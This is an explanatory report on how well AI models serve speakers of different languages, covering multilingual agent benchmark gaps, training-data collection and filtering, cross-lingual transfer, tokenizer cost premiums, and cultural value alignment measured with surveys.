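A model with a larger gap can still be the better choice. Gemini had the smallest gap of the seven models, 8.8 points, but Claude solved more tasks in the other ten languages than Gemini or GPT-5.4 did in English.

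These scores count a task as solved if the agent succeeded in any of three attempts. With only one attempt, Claude's gap grows from 9.1 to 14.0 points, and it reaches 17.5 if all three attempts have to succeed. Claude could often do the task in the other language, but less reliably. People normally want an agent to get a task right the first time, so the 14-point gap is closer to what they would notice.

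Some of the gap comes from the test itself. In one task, the agent had to find calendar events whose titles began with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions mistranslated "titles" as job titles, and Claude failed all three attempts in each of these languages but succeeded every time in English. Caciolai and colleagues had AI agents sort a sample of Claude's failures by cause, and five people who checked 140 of the verdicts agreed with 91% of them. By this estimate, the model's own errors accounted for 55% of the gap (nearly 8 of the 14 points), translation errors for 35% and faulty grading for 10%.

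The results were worst in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, although text is plentiful in all three. One cause was that agents searching for a name didn't allow for the different forms it can take in different scripts.

Larger models don't automatically close the gap. Across four sizes of Qwen 3.5, the gap between English and the average of the other languages grew from 8.1 points in the smallest model to 12.7 in the largest. But scores also rose a lot, from about 18% to 32% in English and from about 10% to 19% in the other languages. Relative to English, the other languages therefore improved slightly, from roughly 55% of the English score to 60%.

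### Why exam scores can mislead

GPT-5.4's written medical answers scored as high on average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu as in better-resourced languages. But its scores on agent tasks dropped by an average of about ten points across ten languages, most of which have plenty of text. Both results can be correct because the tasks require different skills.

One difference is that errors add up. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82% of its tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish only 67%. A one-point difference that would barely show on an exam becomes a 15-point difference in finished tasks. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect.

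Agents also have to work out what the user wants done. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian have no articles and usually don't mark plurals, so a translated request may leave it unclear whether the user means one email or several. Caciolai and colleagues found that agents in these languages sometimes did too much as a result. The answer options on an exam often resolve this kind of ambiguity, but an agent has to decide for itself or ask.

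The pattern of failures fits this explanation. Claude's failure rate was 17.0 percentage points higher outside English. Taking the wrong number of actions accounted for 10.6 of those points, and poor written replies for another 6.2. Errors with quantities or categories hardly increased. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 also used more of their actions to look things up and fewer to make changes.

Writing in a language is harder for a model than reading it, because the model has to produce every word and ending itself. It can answer a multiple-choice question with a patchy vocabulary, as long as it understands enough of the text to choose an answer.

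Some evidence of this comes from PluraMath, for which Hämmerl and colleagues used Gemini to translate the 500 problems into Turkish, Amharic and Chuvash, a Turkic language with about a million native speakers, mostly in Russia. Reviewers then revised 179 of the Turkish problems, 126 of the Amharic ones and 496 of the Chuvash ones. Some reviewers were probably stricter than others, and a revision could be as small as a corrected formula, so the difference between Turkish and Amharic may mean little. Those factors less easily explain why reviewers revised nearly every Chuvash problem.

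TrainAI's press release *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026) is at most weak evidence for the same conclusion. It reports that leading models scored below 50% for grammar in some of the 30 languages tested. But it promotes the company's own benchmark, and the comparison with a coin flip only makes sense if each question has two possible answers.

### A rough grouping

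The table groups languages by how well the best current models are likely to serve their speakers. It covers only accuracy and writing quality, and the boundaries between groups are a matter of judgement.

| Quality | Languages | What a user can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Best | English | The highest or nearly the highest scores on most tests, including agent work |
| Very good | German, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian | Exam answers and reading close to English, but less reliable agents |
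| Good, with weak spots | Chinese, Japanese, Hindi, Thai | Good exam answers, with a marked drop in agent work where anyone has tested it |
| Depends on the model | Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba | Good exam answers from the best models and poor ones from many others, with writing that needs checking |
| Weak | Chuvash, Upper Sorbian and similar small languages | Some understanding, but frequent errors in writing |

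Turkish and Indonesian probably belong in the second or third group. The scores here for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba are from 2024, so their places are less certain than those of Swahili and Zulu. The last group has the least evidence behind it. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports scores on tests of linguistic ability that range from 55.4 to 85.5 for Upper Sorbian, which has about 13,000 native speakers, and from 81.8 to 99.3 for Hungarian.

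Most languages don't appear in the table because nobody has tested them, and results from the tested languages are a poor guide to how well models would handle the rest. Swahili and Zulu are both in class 2 of the Joshi scale, but the HealMed models lost nearly twice as much accuracy in Zulu as in Swahili, so a language's class can't be used to predict its score. Untested languages also tend to have less text than tested ones, so models' performance across all languages is probably worse than the published scores suggest. The largest gap is in tests of agent work. The ten languages that Caciolai and colleagues chose include none from Africa and none from the bottom three Joshi classes, so their results can't show how well an agent would handle an inbox in Hausa.

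## Why does training favour some languages over others?

Developers can't change how much people have written in each language, but they choose which text to keep, how often to repeat it and how many languages to put into one model. Those choices can widen or narrow the gap between languages.

### How much text each language has

Many training collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit foundation adds to every month. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, give the shares of the archive for 30 languages, including these:

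| Language | Speakers, including second-language speakers | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| English | Over 1.5 billion | 41.06% |
| German | 135 million | 5.98% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.1 billion | 4.99% |
| Spanish | 560 million | 4.66% |
| Czech | 10 million | 1.15% |
| Arabic | 370 million | 0.65% |
| Nepali | 32 million | 0.053% |

The archive holds about 65 times as much Czech per speaker as Arabic. Hindi makes up only about 0.2% of the archive, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset of Indian languages. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, each make up about 0.0001%, or one page in a million.

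The datasets that people have already cleaned and packaged are even more lopsided. On Hugging Face, English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the total volume and Arabic ones 0.2%, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026).

Each language's share of the crawl also depends on where the crawler starts. Burchell explains in a post for the Common Crawl Foundation that the crawler explores outwards from a list of known sites, so it can easily miss a language whose sites aren't on the list. The foundation now accepts suggestions from speakers, and a research institute in Qatar has donated 30,000 web domains from the Arabic-speaking world.

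Developers can choose a different mix of languages from the web's. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text that was roughly 93% English. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) reports that only 8% of the training tokens for Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, were in languages other than English. Both models are now out of date, and most leading developers don't publish the current language mix of their training data.

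Language proportions vary widely between public collections, even when they all come from web crawls. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) report that English makes up 78% of the tokens in FineWeb and FineWeb2 combined, 55% in their own HPLT 3.0 and 38% in Google's MADLAD-400.

Some of this variation comes from how the teams handle duplicates. For most languages, Oepen and colleagues removed near-copies of a page across the whole collection. For English, Russian and Chinese, they removed them only within each crawl, to save computing time, so an English page found in ten crawls could appear in the data ten times. That probably helps explain why English rose from 35% of the tokens in HPLT 2.0 to 55% in HPLT 3.0, though the newer version also uses much more of Common Crawl.

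### How filters lose small languages

Before training, developers use a program to sort web pages by language. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) uses one with labels for 1,880 languages. A page in any other language ends up in the wrong collection or is discarded.

The program also gives a confidence score for each page, and developers drop pages below some threshold. mC4, an earlier collection, used a threshold of 0.7 for every language. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on text filtered at different thresholds and found that a single threshold doesn't suit all languages. The best thresholds were above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian but around 0.3 for Swahili. Even that low threshold removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili.

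Language identification is much less reliable on web pages than on clean text. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight identification programs on web text in 109 languages, labelled by volunteers who were mostly language researchers working in languages they speak. Counting only languages it covers, the program that Penedo and colleagues used had an F1 score of 96.5 out of 100 on professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text. F1 combines how much of a language's text a program finds with how often its labels are right. One reason for the lower score on web text is that the program's training text for many small languages came almost entirely from the Bible.

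Text in rare languages is also harder to collect, because even a low error rate can fill the collection with pages in other languages. Suppose a crawl has 10 million pages, of which 1,000 are in a small language. A program correctly labels 90% of those pages and wrongly gives the same label to 0.1% of the others. It collects 900 correct pages and about 10,000 wrong ones, so about 92% of the collection is in other languages.

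Penedo and colleagues report that text in a larger related language sometimes makes up more than 90% of the text collected for a small language. They estimated contamination above 10% for about a third of their roughly 1,900 languages, and for these they kept only pages that contained words distinctive of the language or had a web address that pointed to it. Speakers who checked a sample of the HPLT 3.0 dataset found that between 66% and 75% of the Bosnian documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. This may do little harm because Bosnian and Serbian are so close, but the Asturian collection also contained a lot of Spanish.

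Quality filters come next, removing spam and gibberish with simple rules, such as a limit on average word length or a minimum number of very common words. Developers usually designed these rules for English. German words are longer on average and Chinese ones shorter, so a limit set for English can remove good text in other languages. Penedo and colleagues set the limits separately for each language, using statistics from sources such as Wikipedia. Models trained on the resulting data beat those trained on earlier multilingual collections in 11 of 14 languages. In some languages, though, a collection that experts had filtered by hand was better still.

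The text that remains after filtering often comes from a very narrow range of sources. FineWeb2 has 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them contain at least 10,000 documents. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model could learn a language's grammar from scripture without learning how its speakers talk about everyday things like a fever or a bus timetable.

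### Repeating text from small languages

Developers can partly make up for unequal amounts of text by drawing on the smaller collections more often. A common method is to raise each language's share to a power a between 0 and 1, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. If language i has share pᵢ of the text, its share of training is

qᵢ = pᵢ^a / (p₁^a + p₂^a + … + pₙ^a)

A power of 1 leaves the shares as they are, and a power of 0 makes them all equal. With shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, a power of 0.5 means taking square roots, which add up to 1.349:

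| Share of the text | Square root | Share of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.949 | 70.3% | 0.78 times |
| 9% | 0.300 | 22.2% | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 0.100 | 7.4% | 7.4 times |

This reduces the largest language's training by a fifth and gives the smallest over seven times as much as it would otherwise get, but it adds no new text. If the developer has collected a trillion tokens and trains for a trillion, the model is trained on the smallest language's 10 billion tokens about 7.4 times.

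Repeated text is worth less each time. Longpre and colleagues estimate the value of D tokens of training on a language that has only U different tokens as

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ controls how quickly repetition stops helping. With a λ of 0.5 (a made-up value), the 74 billion tokens of the smallest language would be worth about 29 billion tokens of fresh text, and no amount of repetition could bring that above 30 billion. In their experiments, models trained on Hindi and Swahili showed clearly diminishing returns after many repetitions.

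This method works poorly for the smallest languages because it repeats their text too often. If each language's share of Common Crawl were raised to the power of 0.5, a model would read each Fijian page about 640 times as often as each English one. Another method, UniMax, spreads training across languages as evenly as it can while limiting how many times any text repeats. Even if every language had the same number of tokens, the amount of content would differ because of token premiums, the extra tokens some languages need to express the same content.

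### What one language learns from another

A model that has learned about malaria in English may be able to use some of that knowledge in Swahili. This cross-lingual transfer is the main reason models can do better in small languages than those languages' share of the training text would suggest.

Longpre and colleagues, who work at Google, MIT and two other universities, ran 774 training experiments to measure this and related effects. They trained models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters on text from MADLAD-400, which covers more than 400 languages, and tested them in 48 of those languages. They measured loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

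To see whether one language helps a model learn another, the researchers trained a model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone and recorded its loss. They then trained a second model on equal parts of both languages and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. If it needs 84 billion, half of them in the target language, the other language has contributed nothing and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, −0.5. The researchers measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest of the 1,444 from other training results.

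English was among the five most helpful training partners for 19 of 30 languages, followed by French (16) and Spanish (13). Related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian also helped each other. But the average score was negative, at −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so training on one language often hinders learning another. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. When one language helped another, the reverse wasn't reliably true unless the two shared a script and family.

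English isn't always the best language for training a model on a task it will perform in other languages. In *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026) trained two older models, XLM-R and mT5, on a task in one language and tested them in others. On a topic-sorting test in 762 languages, XLM-R lost 44.9% of its best possible score when always trained in English, but only 10.0% when a program chose the training language based on its similarity to the target language and on earlier results. On another topic test, however, English was a better choice for XLM-R than any language the selection methods suggested.

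### The curse of multilinguality

Training a model of fixed size on more languages tends to raise its loss in each one. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. The languages share the same parameters, so an adjustment that improves the model in one language can make it worse in another.

Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula to this effect:

loss = L₀ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

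Here K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data were, and the other letters are constants. The curse is real but fairly mild. Quadrupling the number of languages multiplies the first fraction by 4^0.11, or about 1.16, because the languages share the model's limited capacity. It multiplies the second by 4^−0.04, or about 0.95, because training on one language also helps the model with others.

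According to the formula, covering four times as many languages without making the model worse at the existing ones takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many training tokens in total. Since 2.74 / 4 is about 0.68, each language needs about 32% less text than before. The computation needed for training depends on parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of about 3.8, almost as fast as the number of languages.

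This rule is more useful for planning a model in 50 well-documented languages than one in 1,000. It assumes that every language supplies the same amount of text and that none of it is repeated, which is impossible for most small languages. Longpre and colleagues also tested much smaller models than today's best models, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers.

English lost the most performance from sharing a model with other languages, since it gains less from them than they gain from it. A developer who cares mostly about English scores therefore has a reason to keep other languages' share of the training data small. The loss is smaller in larger models, which may be part of why the best models of 2026 do so well in Swahili and Zulu.

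Despite the curse, most languages are better off starting from a shared model than alone. Longpre and colleagues found that further training of a multilingual model beat training a new one from scratch until the training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. HPLT 3.0 has about 3 billion tokens of Basque, 81 billion of Ukrainian and 126 billion of Czech, all below that range. (The two teams count tokens differently, so the comparison is rough.)

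### Are some languages harder for models to learn?

Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* and concluded that performance gaps between languages come mostly from design choices. The choices they identify are using tokenizers that split words badly, allocating training by tokens instead of content, and sharing parameters among very different languages.

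The strongest argument that some languages are inherently harder for models to learn concerns word endings. In a language like Finnish, one noun can take dozens of forms, so each form appears less often than the two forms of an English noun. Early studies, one of 21 languages and another of 50, found that models predicted such languages less well. Later studies found a much weaker effect once they controlled for how the tokenizer split words and how much content the model had been trained on. A tokenizer that splits the same ending differently in different words makes the pattern harder for the model to learn. Shani and colleagues add that children learn whatever language they grow up with.

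The ATLAS experiments fit this view. When Longpre and colleagues trained models on one language at a time, extra data and parameters helped about equally in English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, at least until the Hindi and Swahili text began to repeat. Some of these languages could still be harder to learn at every stage, even though they improve at similar rates.

I would not go from there to the idea that better design could close the gap by itself.

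Shani and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't estimate how much of the gap each cause explains. The studies they review mostly show gaps shrinking, not disappearing. They also concede that there is little evidence on truly low-resource languages. No developer can train a model on equal amounts of English and Dzongkha, as researchers can with two languages in an experiment.

The amount of text in a language still matters a great deal. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. Languages with little text also tend to have fewer tools and less attention from developers, so the amount of text may not explain the whole correlation. The gap between languages has been narrowing with newer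 models, which suggests that the languages themselves aren't the obstacle.

Shani and colleagues are probably right that few languages are inherently hard for a model. But better design would help some languages more than others. Hindi has a small share of the web, but the web is very large, so better filters, tokenizers and sampling could help a lot. They would help less with Dzongkha, which needs text that nobody has put online.

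### Translated and AI-written text

Machine translation is one way to get more text for under-represented languages. Oepen and colleagues use it to turn very good English documents into extra training text. A model can then train on new text instead of repeating the same pages, and the translations can cover subjects such as medicine that a collection of Bible pages leaves out.

However, machine translation is usually worst in these same languages, and a model trained on its mistakes may learn them as correct usage. If a program translates "eight in the morning" as *saa nane*, the model learns the wrong hour for Neema's patient. Even a perfect translation keeps the English writer's subjects and assumptions, so it adds little about local food, law or disease.

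Developers also train on AI-written text without meaning to. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has recently been growing by about 8 percentage points a year. It is higher in English than in other languages, though the estimate for other languages is less certain because it relies on only one of the study's two detectors. The other detector caught only 15% of the AI text in a multilingual test.

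A lower share of AI text doesn't necessarily make small languages safer, because they have less human writing to outweigh a model's errors, and those errors could pass from one generation of models to the next. Developers could favour the most widely linked sites, where only 11.6% of pages contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least linked. But the least linked sites include those of local organisations and small businesses, where much of a language's everyday writing is likely to be.

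### The September 2026 pledge

On 21 September 2026, 60 signatories promised to work on the shortage of data and tools. They aim for an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to be able to use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation, along with African and Indian language groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat. Meta and the Chinese developers are not on the list.

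They plan to build openly licensed language data, create tests that track progress, turn the data into working tools and get those tools to people safely. Including speech makes sense because many people speak a language they rarely write, and web pages can't supply recordings of it.

*Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint statement from the Gates Foundation, says that "The barrier is no longer the technology" and calls for a decision to collect good data with speakers' consent. The statement is right that the smallest languages mainly lack data. But there are technical barriers too, because programs can misidentify the language of web text, and repeating the same text in training helps less each time.

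The statement gives no budget, no list of languages and no minimum quality that would count as being able to use AI. Without one, the signatories could claim success for a language that a model merely accepts. They expect to work out the coalition's structure and governance over the coming year.

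## Why does the same text cost more in some languages?

The same message costs more in most languages than in English because it takes more tokens. The main reason is that a tokenizer learns its list of tokens from a sample of text. If most of the sample is English, most of the tokens will be useful only for English. The writing system also matters, because letters in some scripts take more bytes to store than letters in others.

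### How a tokenizer learns its pieces

A byte is a number from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, an English letter takes one byte and an Arabic or Cyrillic letter takes two. A character in Tamil, Devanagari (the script of Hindi) or Ethiopic (the script of Amharic) takes three. A six-character Tamil word therefore starts out as 18 bytes.

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes. The training program starts with the 256 single bytes as its vocabulary. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs in the sample, joins the most frequent pair into a new piece, and replaces that pair everywhere. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary is full.

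Suppose the whole sample is "the then the hen the ሰላም". The last word is Amharic for "peace", and its three letters take nine bytes. As in most tokenizers, pieces can't run across spaces.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 5 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 4 | the |
| 3 | The first two bytes of each Amharic letter | 3 | Part of a letter |

If the vocabulary has room for only two new pieces, "the" becomes a single token while the Amharic word stays at nine tokens. Adding a third piece reduces the Amharic word to six tokens, none of which is a whole letter.

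Real vocabularies often have between 100,000 and 260,000 pieces and are built from far larger samples. Thousands of English words are still more common in those samples than almost any Amharic word, so English fills much of the vocabulary. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer, from 2023, covered only about one character per token in Hindi and Marathi.

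A mostly English training sample is only one cause. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages. Even with the same method, amount of text and vocabulary size, some languages needed many more tokens than others for the same content. One reason is that languages differ in where they put spaces, which limit how long a token can get.

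### Measuring the token premium

Researchers measure the token premium by counting the tokens in sentences that translators have put into many languages. Counting tokens per word gives a different result, because some languages express more in a single word. Arnett and colleagues mention an Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". A token count can also look low because the tokenizer has replaced text it can't represent with an "unknown" marker. *Inherited Weights* (2026) reports that the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, does this to up to half of a text in non-Latin scripts.

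The best-known measurements are from 2023 and are now out of date. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that GPT-4 needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for the same text in English, 3 times as many for Arabic and 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, found that ChatGPT needed up to five times as many tokens for some of the languages it supported as for others.

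### How large is the premium in 2026?

Premiums have fallen a lot since then, but not everywhere. Arimbur and colleagues measured them for the languages of India on about 2,000 translated sentences:

| Language | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
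| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.78 |

OpenAI's newer tokenizer cut the premium for Tamil by almost three quarters but did not reduce it for Santali, which has its own script, Ol Chiki. The tokenizer from Sarvam, an Indian developer, was built for Indian languages and has a moderate premium for all of them. Mizo uses Latin letters and still costs nearly twice as much as English, so an unusual script can't be the whole explanation.

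European languages also need more tokens than English. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) compared seven tokenizers and found that French needed 31% to 58% more. Part of that gap exists whatever the tokenizer, because the French translations were 18% longer in characters. Chinese ranged from 5% fewer tokens than English on DeepSeek's tokenizer to 40% more on Mistral's. The choice of model matters most for languages like Khmer, which needed 2.4 times as many tokens as English on Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer and 14.3 times as many on Mistral's.

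*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that the GPT-5 tokenizer uses 1.35 times as many tokens per word for Hausa as for English, 1.54 times as many for Swahili and 7.36 times as many for Amharic. The Swahili figure is close to the 1.5 assumed for Neema's clinic. An Amharic word often expresses what takes several English words, so the premium for the same content is probably below 7.36. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between tokenizers on the same text, such as the one between GPT-5 and Gemma 4, whose Amharic figure is 2.47, about a third of GPT-5's.

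A premium compares a language's token count with English's on the same tokenizer, so it can't show which developer's model uses fewer tokens. Serval found that the tokenizer used by Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 split an English news collection into 84,000 tokens, while the other six tokenizers produced 52,000 to 54,000. The Claude tokenizer's French premium of 1.45 is lower than Llama 3's 1.58, but it produced far more French tokens.

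Differences between developers can be larger in other scripts. The language-services company RWS had eight models write texts in eight languages and counted the characters per token. RWS's *One model, all languages, all tasks?* reports that in Arabic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.48 characters per token and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.23. At those rates, a 1,000-character message takes about 676 tokens on Claude and 310 on Gemini. RWS's *Multilingual LLM synthetic data generation study 2.0* reports that Claude used up to 3.5 times as many tokens as other models in some languages. These figures are averages over text each model wrote itself, so they don't compare token counts for identical text. Both models now have successors.

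### What users pay

Arimbur and colleagues worked out the monthly cost of an imaginary customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English. The table converts their rupee estimates into dollars, rounded:

| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | $600 | $100 | $38 |
| Hindi | $940 | $160 | $50 |
| Tamil | $1,190 | $200 | $56 |
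| Odia | $3,000 | $500 | $55 |

The price per token matters more than the premium here. Odia on GPT-5 mini costs less than English on GPT-4o. If Claude uses 676 tokens for an Arabic message and Gemini uses 310, Claude is cheaper only if its price per token is less than about 46% of Gemini's. The estimates assume that the whole chat is in the user's language. Fixed instructions in English would narrow the gap between languages.

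Long conversations can widen the price gap between languages. Many programs resend the whole conversation with each new message, and some developers charge more for long inputs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens for inputs of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. In Serval's simulation, a French conversation crossed that threshold at turn 29, and the same conversation in English crossed it at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, although French used 1.41 times as many tokens.

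Indian users could once save tokens by typing their language in Latin letters. This cut the count by roughly half to three quarters on GPT-4's tokenizer. It makes little difference for most languages on GPT-4o's tokenizer, and it usually increases the count on Sarvam's.

### Length limits and speed

A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, including the conversation so far. If the limit is 128,000 tokens, a text in a language with a premium of 2 can hold only as much content as 64,000 tokens of English. For Odia, which has a premium of 5.01 on the GPT-5 tokenizer, the equivalent is about 25,500 tokens of English.

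The extra tokens some languages need were a severe problem in 2023, when ChatGPT's limit was 4,096 tokens. Ahia and colleagues found that putting solved examples in the prompt improved results in most languages, but on a news-summarizing test, most Telugu and Amharic items left no room for even one. Limits are far higher now, so the extra tokens matter mainly for long documents and for agents that accumulate a long history.

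A higher premium also means a longer wait for the answer, as in the example of Neema's clinic. A longer question adds less delay, because a model can process the input tokens together.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the language of that reasoning can affect the cost more than the language of the answer. RWS found that reasoning made up nearly 90% of the tokens GPT-5 produced. Suppose an answer takes 900 tokens of reasoning and 100 of text in English, and Tamil needs twice as many tokens for the same content. If the model reasons in English and answers in Tamil, it produces 1,100 tokens, or 10% more. If it also reasons in Tamil, it produces 2,000. RWS cites research suggesting that many models reason mostly in English or Chinese whatever language the user writes in, which would keep the extra cost down.

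### Does splitting words also lower accuracy?

The evidence is mixed on whether models understand a language less well when its text is split into more tokens. Serval cites a study of 16 African languages by Lundin and colleagues, in which accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word. Somide compared premiums with GPT-4o's scores in 15 African languages and found a correlation of only 0.04. GPT-4o averaged 59% in Amharic, which had by far the highest premium, but scored only 37% in Wolof, which had a premium of 1.52.

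Fifteen languages are too few to rule out a modest effect. The amount of training text also differs between languages, which could hide or mimic an effect of the tokenizer.

A better test is to train models that differ only in their tokenizers. Foroutan and colleagues did this with 3-billion-parameter models, giving some an ordinary tokenizer and others one designed to treat languages more equally. With the fairer tokenizer, scores were slightly higher in 14 of 22 languages and slightly lower in 6, but most of these differences were within the margin of error. The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit because the models were weak. The one with the ordinary tokenizer scored 43% in English, where guessing would give 35.5%.

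Shani and colleagues argue that where a tokenizer cuts a word may matter as well as how often. Arimbur and colleagues found that no tokenizer they tested placed more than 35% of its cuts inside Hindi and Marathi words between meaningful parts. Still, Wolof's low score suggests that efficient tokenization can't make up for a lack of training text.

### Can developers make tokenizers fairer?

Charging by the character instead of the token would shift the unfairness between languages without removing it. Based on counts by Petrov and colleagues, Chinese users would pay about a third of the English price for the same content, and Shan users would pay 42% more than English users.

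A larger vocabulary helps if the new pieces go to languages that lack them. Meta expanded its vocabulary from 128,000 pieces in Llama 3.1 to about 200,000 in Llama 4 and trained on much more multilingual text. Somide's figure for Amharic fell from 9.68 to 3.05. But OpenAI doubled its vocabulary without helping Santali, and Arnett and colleagues found that no single vocabulary size gave all languages similar token counts.

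Every piece also takes up space in the model. *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream*, an essay on Hugging Face, points out that even 4,000 pieces for each of 340 languages would total 1.36 million. Models with about 4 billion parameters often use 2,560 of them for each piece, so that many pieces would take up about 3.5 billion parameters, nearly as many as the whole model has now.

With a fixed vocabulary size, tokenizers that encode one language more efficiently tend to encode another less efficiently. Serval trained small French–English tokenizers and found that raising the French share of the sample from 0% to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Going from 25% to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. Adding a little text in a neglected language can therefore greatly reduce its premium, at least when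 only two languages share the vocabulary.

Foroutan and colleagues changed the merging rule. Before each merge, their program checks which language needs the most tokens for the same content, then joins the most frequent pair in that language. They measured inequality across 30 languages with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens. The coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.007, with almost no change in the overall token count. The ordinary tokenizer in this test was already fairly even because its sample gave extra weight to smaller languages, so a developer with a mostly English sample would have more to gain.

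Arnett and colleagues also had some success by giving each language its own vocabulary size and by letting pieces run across spaces. They didn't train any models with these tokenizers, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. A developer also can't simply put a fairer tokenizer into a finished model, because the model has learned to work with the old pieces. At the least, the developer has to retrain the part of the model that represents tokens.

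The most radical remedy is to drop the vocabulary and have the model process bytes directly. This removes the advantage that English gets from a mostly English sample, but not the one it gets from UTF-8. For ByT5, a 2022 byte-level model, Petrov and colleagues found premiums of 0.93 for Chinese, 1.60 for Arabic, 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan. The premiums for Burmese and Shan were much higher on GPT-4's tokenizer, at 11.7 and 15. But Arabic now has a lower premium on an ordinary tokenizer than on ByT5, with Serval's test finding 1.43 on GPT-5's.

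Reading bytes also makes text in every language longer. A thousand English letters become a thousand steps instead of roughly 200, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run. Newer designs therefore group bytes before the main part of the model processes them. One of these, MAGNET, learns separately for each script where to divide the text, and Arnett and colleagues report that this treats languages more equally. Others group bytes by how predictable they are, and in 2025 Foroutan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied whether those designs treat languages equally.

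## Whose values do models express?

A model can be accurate and cheap to use in a language and still express opinions that few speakers of that language share. Researchers usually study this by giving models opinion surveys that people have taken. When the prompt doesn't mention a country, most models answer more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. It is less clear how precisely anyone can measure this tendency.

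### Putting a survey to a model

Researchers most often use the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked people about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. The round from 2017 to 2022 covers 66 countries, with more than 1,000 people in each. A researcher asks a model one of the survey's questions, such as how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, and tells it to reply with a number only. The researcher then compares the model's answers with those of people in each country to measure its cultural alignment, which here means similarity of opinions rather than knowledge of local customs.

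### Five GPT models on a map of values

The best-known study of this kind is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2024). It tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all now out of date. The ten questions covered happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities children should learn.

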